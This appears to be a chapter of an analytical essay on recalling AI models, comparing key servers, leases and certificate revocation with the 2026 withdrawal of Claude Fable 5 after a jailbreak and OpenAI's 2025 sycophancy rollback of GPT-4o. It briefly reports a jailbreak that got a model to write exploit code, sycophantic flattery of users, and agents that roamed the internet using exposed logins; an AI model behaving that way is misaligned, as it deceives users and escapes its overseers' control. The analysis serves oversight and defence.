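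Many recalls would not meet resistance. A hospital whose diagnostic model turns out to miss tumours will want to stop using it, and the main risk is that somebody overlooks a machine or forgets a backup. In such cases Perlman's assumptions are about right, and a key server is useful even without special hardware, because nobody has to find every copy.

### When stopping most copies is enough

X-pire! helps Anna even if it works imperfectly. If 200 people saw her party photograph and three saved it, the other 197 can no longer look it up, and a future employer will probably never see it. Backes and colleagues defended their system on these grounds.

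Some model recalls are similar. If a model gives wrong medicine doses, the harm depends on how many people use it, so ending 99% of its use prevents roughly 99% of further harm. But if a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the harm depends on who has the remaining 1%. Those users are unlikely to be typical, because people who plan to misuse a model have the strongest motive to keep a copy. Gerling's defence of X-pire!, that collectors cannot know which photograph will matter in ten years, does not help either, because people can often tell on the day of release that a model is powerful.

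The surviving copy may also be more dangerous than the one the developer released. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain conclude that losing control after release is acceptable for weak models, because even their worst misuse does limited harm, but becomes more harmful as models become more capable.

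An incomplete recall of a dangerous model is still worth having, though the developer can't assume that it ends the danger. Someone who must find a leaked copy and rent a server to run it faces more work, and more chances of getting caught, than someone who can type a question into an app.

### Lazy revocation

Long before anyone wanted to recall a language model, designers of encrypted file systems faced the problem of readers who might already have copies. Kallahalla, Riedel and colleagues (2003) built *Plutus*, a system for sharing files on servers that the users don't trust. The owner encrypts the files and gives the keys to chosen readers. When a reader loses permission, the strict response is to re-encrypt every affected file with a new key and send that key to the remaining readers. This is a lot of work if readers often lose permission, and they do. In seven months of records from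 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kallahalla and colleagues counted 29,203 removals of users from access lists, or about 140 a day.

Plutus therefore uses lazy revocation, an idea from an earlier system called Cepheus. It re-encrypts a file with a new key only when somebody changes the file. The removed reader can still open unchanged files but not anything written later. Kallahalla and colleagues argue that this loses little security, because the reader could have copied the old files "onto floppy disks" while still allowed to read them.

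Fu, Kamara and Kohno, in *Key Regression*, apply the same reasoning to publishers who send encrypted content to paying members. When a member leaves, the publisher changes the key for future content and leaves the old content alone, since the member may have stored it already. To avoid sending new members a long list of old keys, the publisher can link the keys in a chain, with each key the hash of the one after it:

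$$K_{i-1} = H(K_i)$$

A member with $K_5$ can compute $K_4$, $K_3$ and so on, but cannot work forwards to $K_6$. Fu and colleagues found a weakness in such chains: a former member can recognise $K_6$, because hashing it gives $K_5$, so the new key does not look fully random to that person. They constructed an example in which two components, each secure by its own standard, together encrypt all content under the same known key. To fix this, they give members a secret from which they can derive the current key and earlier secrets, so the keys are no longer links in the chain. They could then prove, under standard assumptions, that future keys look random to former members. They offer no comparable protection for past content, because none is possible once a member has saved it.

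Oesch and colleagues make the same distinction for AI models on devices. A revoked device gets no new versions or keys, but revocation "cannot recall weights already extracted". A customer who has extracted version 5 of a model may lose access to version 6 and still run version 5 indefinitely.

Lazy revocation is good independent support for doubting that users keep nothing, because its designers were solving a different problem and had no stake in whether photographs or models can expire. It is weaker evidence about how often users keep copies, because the designers assumed that a reader might have made one and did not measure how many had. Kallahalla and colleagues also acknowledge giving up some security to save work, since a removed reader who never made a copy can still make one afterwards.

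A developer with a key server has less reason to use lazy revocation. Withholding a 32-byte key stops every customer who has not extracted the weights, and the developer does not have to encrypt the weights again. It should therefore revoke the key even if it suspects that some copies have leaked. The reasoning behind lazy revocation applies only to people who have had the file in readable form, and users of a hosted model never have.

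## Recalling a model that runs on the developer's servers

A developer can recall a hosted model without encrypting anything. Users never receive the weights and need the developer's servers for every answer, so the first three premises hold without a key, unless someone steals or imitates the model.

A program that sends a request names the model it wants, so the developer can end access by changing how its servers respond to that name. After Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a request for it returned error 404, the web's usual code for something that doesn't exist, with a suggestion to use Claude Opus 4.8. The weights still existed. Anthropic had done the equivalent of withholding a key, and it restored access 19 days later.

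Refusing requests also stops a model in the middle of a long job. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advertised Fable 5 as able to work on complex tasks for extended periods without intervention. A model working this way, usually called an agent, uses software tools over many steps and normally needs a new answer from the server at each one, so it cannot continue past the step it is on when the refusals begin.

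The remaining premise, that a refusal reaches every copy, depends partly on other companies. The withdrawal of Fable 5 tested it in public.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Addressing concerns about what the underlying model could do would require withdrawing both.

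Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

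Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both models were still running when the 90 minutes ended.

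Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 pm. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Herrera and Nolan report that he also warned of criminal and civil penalties. According to Reuters, he said he imposed the requirement because he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

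Anthropic complied that evening but objected in public. It wrote that it had seen the technique find only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

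Anthropic stood to gain from that result. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When the committee asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested both the original and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence favours Anthropic's technical argument, though the government may have had information that it did not share. If Anthropic is right, the recall did little to keep these abilities from attackers, who could have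 used another model.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

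### Four hours and 38 minutes

Outsiders recorded enough of the Friday evening to reconstruct it almost to the minute. Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a monitoring service's copy of Anthropic's status notice, lists the notice at 12:50 am on June 13, with no time zone. If the time is in UTC, as is common for such services, Anthropic posted the notice at 8:50 pm Eastern Time. That fits with a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, who was already quoting Anthropic's statement at 9:01 pm. Willison then ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute until it stopped answering. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) gives the time of AWS's notice to its own customers.

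| Eastern Time, June 12 | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order | – |
| About 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts its status notice | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 pm | AWS posts its notice | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:57 pm | Willison's script gets its last answer | 4 h 36 min |
| 9:59 pm | Willison's script gets an error | 4 h 38 min |

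Anthropic announced nothing for the first three and a half hours, three quarters of this time. In that period it had to read the order, work out whether it could comply without cutting everyone off, and decide what to do. Axios reports that Amodei and others also argued their case to the administration after learning that the controls were coming. Engineers may have been preparing the shutdown in the meantime, so the decision itself could have taken much less time.

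Anthropic also had to pass the order on to its cloud partners. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's, but neither company has said when Anthropic made its request, which may have come before either notice.

Enforcement was the last step. Fable 5 kept answering Willison for more than an hour after Anthropic's notice, which was titled "We've suspended access". Anthropic may have been switching off one service or group of users at a time. For Willison's account, only 61 seconds passed between the last answer and the error. Refusing a user is evidently fast, and most of the delay came from people deciding and organisations coordinating.

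Willison's test covers one account, and other users may have lost access earlier or later. Axios puts the end of access at around 10 pm, as do Herrera and Nolan, so the figure of 4 hours 38 minutes is probably close for most people. The choice of starting point matters more. The shutdown took nearly nine hours from the government's phone call at 1 pm, and the public had access to the model, which the government came to regard as a threat, for a little over three days after its release.

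### Cloud partners and resellers

Many customers used Fable 5 without dealing with Anthropic directly, some of them through Amazon Bedrock, which offers several developers' models in Amazon's cloud. Anthropic could not end Bedrock access alone. In a notice that IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces in full, Amazon told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "for all users in all regions". Amazon complied, and on June 15 it confirmed that both models were still unavailable everywhere, according to Pingoru (2026).

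Amazon had good reason to cooperate, since its own researchers had found the jailbreak and a government order had prompted the request. A cloud provider in another country, or one in a dispute with the developer, might take longer or refuse. A developer that wants to be able to recall its model therefore needs contracts that specify how quickly each partner must act.

Other companies pass their users' requests on to a model that someone else runs. These companies can't keep the model available once the developer or its cloud partner stops answering requests, so the recall works without their help. But their products may break. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, had offered Fable 5 as a choice in its chat assistant. According to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), everyone who chose it on June 13 got an error, and the failed requests raised error rates in the company's systems. GitLab's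 engineers fixed this by removing Fable 5 from the services behind the assistant, and users had to pick another model by hand.

Netlify, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that forwards requests to various AI models. It told its customers at 4:25 am Eastern Time on June 13 that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). The notice came almost six and a half hours after Willison's script had stopped getting answers, so customers who sent requests to the model in that time would have seen errors before Netlify told them about the problem.

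GitHub handled the change more smoothly. It had offered Fable 5 in Copilot, its programming assistant, which people use on GitHub's website, on their phones and inside half a dozen programming tools. On June 12 it suspended the model in all of them, apologised, and told users that the other Claude models still worked (GitHub, 2026). It could suspend the model everywhere in one step because every version of Copilot gets its models through GitHub.

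GitLab's and Netlify's errors were side effects of a recall that had worked. Neither company had to find or delete a copy of the model, and a reseller that did nothing would still have lost access to it. The carmaker with the faulty brakes, by contrast, depends on each owner to bring the car in.

Bringing a model back through other companies can take longer than removing it. Anthropic reopened its own services on July 1 and promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* describes a developer's attempt to use Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud after its return. One of Amazon's interfaces still returned a message in every region the developer tried saying that the model did not exist. The test does not establish the cause, which may have been a setting on the developer's side.

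### Why an order about foreigners ended access for everyone

Lutnick's order restricted only foreign nationals' use of Fable 5, including use inside the United States, because American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents, so Anthropic would have had to establish each user's location, citizenship and immigration status.

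Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address gives a rough idea of where a user is, and a payment card shows which country's bank issued it, but a Canadian engineer in Seattle may have an American address and an American card. Business accounts are harder to check because the developer may know which company pays but nothing about the employees who use the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) mentions one such customer, which used Fable 5, has employees in Canada, and sued to have the order set aside.

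Anthropic risked criminal penalties if it gave a prohibited person access, but none if it refused a permitted one, so the safe choice was to refuse everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect "a global kill switch". He also points out that export controls on the weights themselves could bar some of Anthropic's researchers from the model, including people the company might need to fix the problem.

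Any server that can refuse a request, including a key server, can tell people apart only by the information it has about them. Perlman's server could shut out Fred, the dismissed administrator, because he had his own credential, which the company could cancel. X-pire!'s server could check only a viewer's internet address and whether the viewer had the encrypted picture, so it could not have hidden Anna's photograph from her employer while keeping it visible to her friends.

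Recalling a model from a named customer is much easier. A few weeks before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it complied quickly. When Mythos 5 partially returned on June 26, the government approved a list of named organisations that could use it. Mayer Brown reports that the government exempted their foreign employees from the licence requirement, so nobody had to check their nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

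A developer could prepare for orders like the one of June 12 by collecting proof of nationality from all its users. This would make a narrower recall possible, but hundreds of millions of people would have to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot, and resellers would have to do the same checks on their own users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

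A hosted model is easy to recall partly because users never receive its weights. This also weakens the legal case for this order, because it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything to them. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Whether a government should have the power to order a recall is a separate question.

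### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of a hosted model on its own initiative. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI regarded this as a safety problem as well as an annoyance, partly because it might harm people's mental health.

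OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished it the next day. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. It watched the reactions for two days and by Sunday was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. This reduced the harm while OpenAI prepared a full reversal. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

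A post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fits this account. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes him as writing on Tuesday, April 29, that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither is as precise as Willison's log.

OpenAI took 24 hours, more than five times as long as the whole evening at Anthropic, and that doesn't include the time it took to decide. OpenAI says it went slowly to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It also had a harder task than Anthropic, which only had to refuse requests and leave people to choose another model. OpenAI had to move a service with 500 million weekly users, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, onto a different version without interrupting it. And no government had threatened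 OpenAI with penalties. A day is therefore a fair estimate for a careful replacement, but an emergency stop can be much faster.

Noticing the problem caused the bigger delay. The faulty version was fully in use from Friday, and OpenAI did not begin correcting it until late on Sunday. A faster switch would not have helped during those two days, because nobody had decided to use it.

The change to the system prompt has no counterpart in X-pire!, whose key server can only release or withhold a key. A developer that runs the model can also change how it behaves, within hours and for everyone at once. Anthropic did something similar when it brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier. For many faults, changing the model's behavior is better than recalling it, because people keep a working product.

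### What users keep after the refusal

Refusing further requests does not affect what the model has already produced. According to Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter, Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that the payments company Stripe had used the model to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which Anthropic estimated would have taken a team more than two months. Stripe still had that code after June 12. If a recalled model turns out to have written subtly insecure software, that software stays in use until somebody finds and replaces it, and the model's developer may not know where it is.

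Knowledge gained from a model is even harder to recall than code. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised the matter with it. If the suspicion was right, the group still knew about any vulnerabilities it had found between June 9 and June 12. Cutting off Fable 5 stopped the group from finding more that way, but only repairing the affected software could make the earlier discoveries useless.

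The developer of a hosted model at least has a record of what it gave out. GitHub told its customers that Anthropic keeps all prompts to Fable 5 and all its answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Until it deletes this record, a developer could search it for everyone who used a particular jailbreak in the days before a recall, see what they obtained, and warn the owners of the vulnerable software. X-pire!'s server could not have helped Anna in this way, because it recorded which keys it had released but not what viewers did with the pictures.

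Agents leave behind more than text because they act on other people's computers. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes OpenAI models that roamed the internet unchecked for four days and got into at least four services using exposed logins. Shutting off the models prevents further actions, but the services' owners still have to change the passwords, look for altered files and find out what the agent copied.

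## How fast a key can be revoked

X-pire! offers what Backes and colleagues call "instantaneous expiration", but a revocation is instant only at the key server. It takes effect on each device when that device next needs something from the server. If Ben opened the page a minute before Anna revoked access, he still has the photograph on his screen, and his plug-in won't contact the server until he opens the page again.

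Updating the server can also take time, because a large key service runs on machines in many places. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, an encryption key usually stays usable for up to a minute after a customer disables it, and in exceptional cases for several hours. The customer can instead remove a user's permission to use the key, which takes effect within seconds.

Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured how long deleted API keys remain usable. Programs use these keys as passwords to call Google's services, including its Gemini models. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests per second until they all failed. The deleted keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, presumably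 because the deletion had reached some of Google's servers but not others. Google closed Leon's report without fixing the delay. Another type of Google credential stopped working in about 5 seconds, so a service of that size can revoke access much faster.

Some business customers encrypt the data they store with OpenAI under a key they control. A customer can revoke OpenAI's access to this key, but OpenAI's *EKM KMS key lifecycle* says to wait an hour for stored entries on OpenAI's side to expire. After that, any models OpenAI had already fine-tuned on the customer's data stop working. Revoking the key therefore recalls the models, although here the customer holds the key and the developer runs the models.

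### Leases

A lease is permission to use a key for a fixed period, after which the device must renew it. The term comes from Gray and Cheriton (1989). *Leases* defines it as a contract granting "specified rights over property for a limited period of time" and describes its use in office networks where each workstation kept copies of shared files. Checking with the server before every use was slow, but without any checks a workstation's copy could be out of date. A lease of, say, 10 seconds let the workstation use its copy for 10 seconds without checking.

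Before changing a file, the server asks every workstation with a lease on that file to give up the lease. If one does not respond, the server waits for its lease to run out. Leases are useful for a recall because a developer can tell connected devices to stop immediately and knows when the others must stop, even if it never hears from them.

Gray and Cheriton found that short leases were enough to avoid most contacts with the server. If a workstation reads a file $R$ times per second and the lease lasts $t$ seconds, it contacts the server about once in every $1 + Rt$ reads. In their measurements $R$ was 0.864, so a 10-second lease cut these contacts to about a tenth. The server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than if leases had never expired.

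A hosted model works like a lease of zero length. Perlman's storage system, which contacts the key server only at start-up, is close to the other extreme. In her most efficient version, each day's master key is a hash of the previous day's, so the server decrypts only one key and the system can compute up to 30 years of later keys from it. Locking a custom key doesn't affect a machine that already has the key in memory, so a machine that runs for a year without restarting effectively has a one-year lease.

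Publishers often set leases of several weeks on films and documents so that people can use them on a plane. Films downloaded from the streaming service MUBI last 30 days, or 48 hours once the viewer has started watching, according to MUBI's *How long are downloaded films available for?*. Microsoft's protected documents come with a similar licence, which lets a computer open the document without a network connection, and the service checks the reader's rights again only when the licence expires (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Changing the Offline Access Period for Sensitivity Labels*, 2025). The licence lasts 30 days by default, and administrators can set anything from 0 to 65,535 days, or about 179 years (Office 365 for IT Pros). With the default, an employee who opened a document the day before being dismissed could keep reading it offline for another 29 days.

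### The worst case for one copy

Revocation latency is the time from the order to revoke until the last affected copy stops working. For an encrypted local model that runs under a lease, it can be as long as

$$L_{\max} = t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{server}} + T_{\text{lease}} + \varepsilon_{\text{clock}} + t_{\text{unload}}$$

The time needed to revoke a key depends on the time to decide, the time to update the server, the length of the lease, the error in the device's clock, and the time until the device drops the weights already in memory. The whole lease counts because a device may have renewed it just before the update reached the server.

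Suppose a developer takes three hours to decide to revoke a key, its server takes a minute to update, leases last an hour, clocks are accurate to a second, and devices clear their memory within a minute. The last copy would then stop after about 4 hours and 2 minutes. Ten-minute leases would reduce this to 3 hours and 12 minutes, but devices would contact the server six times as often, and most of the delay would still come from the decision. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, most of the delay likewise came before the refusals began. A developer with hourly leases may therefore gain more by rehearsing the decision than by shortening the lease. With 30-day leases, a few hours spent deciding would add little to the total delay.

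Gray and Cheriton point out that a device with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. Accidental drift hardly matters, since a clock that loses a second a day extends a 30-day lease by half a minute. But a customer who controls the clock could set it back by a month. Netflix's *Downloaded title says 'Expired'* tells iPhone users with an expired download to check the phone's date and time, which suggests that the app relies at least partly on the phone's own clock. If a model's lease worked that way, the customer could make $\varepsilon_{\text{clock}}$ as large as they liked.

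In Perlman's system, setting back the storage system's clock does not restore a key that the server has destroyed, but it could make the system keep keys already in its memory for longer. Gray and Cheriton suggest stating a lease as a duration instead of an end date, so that the device's clock only has to run at roughly the right speed. A customer who can slow the clock or restart the count could still extend the lease, so the device needs a timer that the customer cannot change.

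The decrypted weights stay in memory after the key is gone, so erasing them has to be a separate step. If the software checks the lease only when it loads the model, a machine that never restarts can keep running the model indefinitely. Checking before each answer is better, but an agent may work on a single task for hours, so the software should also check repeatedly during a task and erase the weights when the lease ends.

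Most copies stop well before the worst case. If devices renew only when their leases run out, and these times are evenly spread, half of the devices with hourly leases stop within 30 minutes of the server's update. This average matters more than the worst case if the model gives wrong medicine doses, but not if it can help build a weapon.

### Ten million devices

Imagine that ten million phones hold an encrypted local model and renew their leases in this way. The number of renewals per second is the number of phones divided by the length of the lease in seconds. For hourly leases this is

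$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{3{,}600} \approx 2{,}800$$

Ten-minute leases need about 16,700 renewals per second, and 30-day leases only about 4.

Even the higher figure is achievable. X-pire!'s server handled about 3,000 requests per second on an office computer. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites, ran a service that told browsers whether a certificate was still valid. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that this service peaked at more than 140,000 requests per second in 2025. Only about 15,000 of these reached Let's Encrypt's own servers, because a delivery network answered the rest from stored copies. A key server that checks each device's hardware before renewing its lease can't reuse answers this way, and each check takes more work.

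Gray and Cheriton describe a way to avoid individual renewals for rarely changed files that many workstations share. The server regularly broadcasts one message that extends everyone's lease. To change a file, it leaves that file out of the next message and waits for the leases to run out. A developer could similarly publish a signed extension for a model every ten minutes, and ten million phones could fetch copies from a content delivery network. The developer's server would do little work, but it could no longer cut off one customer or check each phone's hardware at every renewal.

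Outages are a bigger problem than load. Suppose the key server fails for four hours and the phones fail closed, meaning they stop working if they cannot reach it to renew their leases. With hourly leases, every phone's lease runs out during the outage, so all ten million stop. With daily leases, four hours is a sixth of the lease, so one phone in six stops, or about 1.7 million. With 30-day leases, four hours is about 0.6% of the lease, so about 56,000 phones stop.

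When the server comes back, all the stopped phones need a lease at once. With hourly leases, a server that can handle only the normal 2,800 renewals per second would take about an hour to serve all ten million phones. The operator therefore needs spare capacity, and each phone should wait a random time before retrying.

Perlman protects against outages by using several independent servers. If any two out of three can unlock a key, the system survives the loss of one, but the owner must get at least two servers to lock the key to revoke it. If any one of the three is enough, the system survives the loss of two, but the owner must reach all three. Extra servers therefore make an outage less likely but may make revocation slower.

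A fleet of company machines is easier to serve than ten million phones. A thousand machines with one-minute leases would send only about 17 renewals per second. Server load would not justify longer leases, but a two-minute network fault would stop every machine that failed closed.

### Renewing halfway through the lease

Devices can guard against short outages by renewing early. Suppose each phone renews when half its lease has passed and keeps trying if there is no answer. It then always has at least half a lease left when an outage begins, at the cost of twice as many renewals:

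| Lease | Renewals per second, at expiry | Phones stopped by a 4-hour outage | Renewals per second, halfway | Phones stopped by a 4-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16,700 | All | 33,300 | All |
| 1 hour | 2,800 | All | 5,600 | All |
| 1 day | 116 | 1 in 6 | 231 | None |
| 30 days | 4 | 0.6% | 8 | None |

Phones with daily leases now keep working through any outage shorter than 12 hours. Phones with hourly leases would survive a 25-minute outage, which would otherwise have stopped about 42% of them, but they still can't outlast a four-hour one.

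The worst case for revocation is still a full hour, because a phone may have renewed its hourly lease just before the server's update. If the server only stops renewing leases, phones keep running for 45 minutes on average, up from 30, because each now has between 30 and 60 minutes left instead of between 0 and 60.

To avoid this, the server can send a signed stop order when a phone tries to renew, and the phone can stop immediately instead of using up its lease. Every connected phone then stops within 30 minutes, and after 15 on average. But a customer who expects the order can disconnect the phone after renewing and use the model for the rest of the hour, so the developer can promise the shorter time only for devices whose owners leave them connected.

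### When no answer comes

Failing closed makes every device depend on the key server. The alternative, failing open, means carrying on when the server doesn't answer. Web browsers have faced this choice for years when checking website certificates.

Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, which are signed files that link a website's name to its public key. If somebody steals the matching private key, they can pose as the website until the certificate expires. The authority can revoke the certificate earlier, but browsers then need to find out. For a long time, they checked by sending a request to the authority's server through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

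*No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on the ImperialViolet blog by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explains why browsers accepted a certificate when a revocation check got no answer. Checks often fail for harmless reasons. Hotel networks, for example, may block the check until a guest logs in, but the login page itself needs a certificate. If browsers had rejected certificates whenever a check went unanswered, anyone who overloaded one authority's server could have taken down many websites.

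But failing open made the checks nearly useless against attackers. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker has to intercept the victim's connection to the website, and can then usually block the check as well. ImperialViolet (2012) compared such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Even a completed check didn't guarantee protection, because an answer stayed valid for some days, so an attacker could save one from before the revocation and present it with the stolen certificate.

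A customer who wants to keep a recalled model can block revocation even more easily than this attacker, because the customer controls the device's network connection. If the device fails open, disconnecting it from the network defeats the recall. A grace period does not solve this, because it extends the lease. A device with an hourly lease that may run for another day without an answer from the key server effectively has a 25-hour lease.

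Failing open can still work when the person at the device isn't trying to block the check. ImperialViolet gives the example of a malicious program sent by email. The sender usually can't interfere with the victim's connection, so checking the program's signature online is worthwhile. A hospital that wants to comply with a recall but has forgotten one machine is a similar case. That machine will get the order to stop if it is online, and a brief server failure will not interrupt the hospital's work.

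Browser makers also tried sending out lists of revoked certificates, so that browsers wouldn't have to ask about each one. Chrome's list contained only about 1% of all revocations, 35,000 out of four million, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Mozilla compressed the full set to about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. Since 2025, its desktop Firefox browser has stored this set and updated it every 12 hours. This made connections faster and eliminated the OCSP requests that had shown the authority which website somebody was about to visit. A key server that renews leases individually has a similar privacy problem, since its renewal requests reveal when and where each device is in use.

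A revocation list can't replace a lease if the user resists, because the list works only if an update reaches the user, whereas a lease ends unless a renewal arrives. ImperialViolet acknowledges that an attacker who controls a user's connection for long enough could block updates to Chrome's list of revoked certificates.

### Letting certificates expire

Certificate authorities and browser makers have increasingly turned to expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, which sets their common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of a website certificate in steps. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also in favour. The limit fell from 398 to 200 days on March 15, 2026. According to Helme, it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

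The forum already required authorities to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in certain cases, but acknowledged that this did not always happen. It called the services that report revocations unreliable but described certificate lifetimes and their enforcement as "incredibly reliable". Even with shorter lifetimes, if nobody checks for revocation, a thief who steals a key on the first day of a 47-day certificate could use it for nearly seven weeks.

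Let's Encrypt went further and switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. In January 2026 it made certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, available to everyone (McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, announced that these certificates would not contain the addresses that browsers use to check for revocation. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* stated in July 2026 that the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days. Short-lived certificates remain optional because many website operators have not fully automated their renewals.

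From March 15, 2027, Chrome will reject certificates from authorities that use a particular type of key. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimates that this affected about one in four unexpired certificates in early December 2026, and that nearly all of them will expire before the deadline. Most website operators will get a replacement at a routine renewal without noticing. Waiting for expiry would also suit a developer retiring an old model over three months, but not one that had to stop a dangerous model the same day.

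Shorter lifetimes leave operators less time to fix a failed renewal. Ristić (2026) notes in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that a website that replaces a 47-day certificate after 30 days has about two weeks to deal with any problem. Browser makers are planning seven-day certificates. A website that replaced one after four days would have three days to fix a problem, and perhaps only one working day if it arose over a weekend. A one-hour lease renewed halfway through leaves 30 minutes, too little time for a person to fix most faults.

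Certificates that expire still need revocation checks, because when a certificate lasts months, a check is the only way to stop a stolen one early. *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Ubuntu operating system had added these checks to curl, a common tool for transferring data.

Certificate expiry is reliable partly because the browser that enforces it belongs to the visitor it protects, who has no reason to set back the clock or remove the check. A customer who wants to keep using a recalled model has a reason to do both, so even a one-minute lease stops that customer only if the machine enforces it despite its owner's attempts to bypass it.

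## Encrypted models on the customer's own machines

A developer can deliver a model much as Anna puts a photograph on Facebook, encrypted, with the key on a server. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that does this with existing AI software. As with X-pire!, the main weakness is that a customer who has received the key can keep it.

### A model file with its own conditions

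Many developers publish weights in Hugging Face's Safetensors format, which stores them in large tables of numbers called tensors. The file begins with a readable header that lists each tensor's name, shape and position, so software can load only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file would hide the header and force the software to decrypt everything first. Zhu and colleagues therefore encrypt only the tensors.

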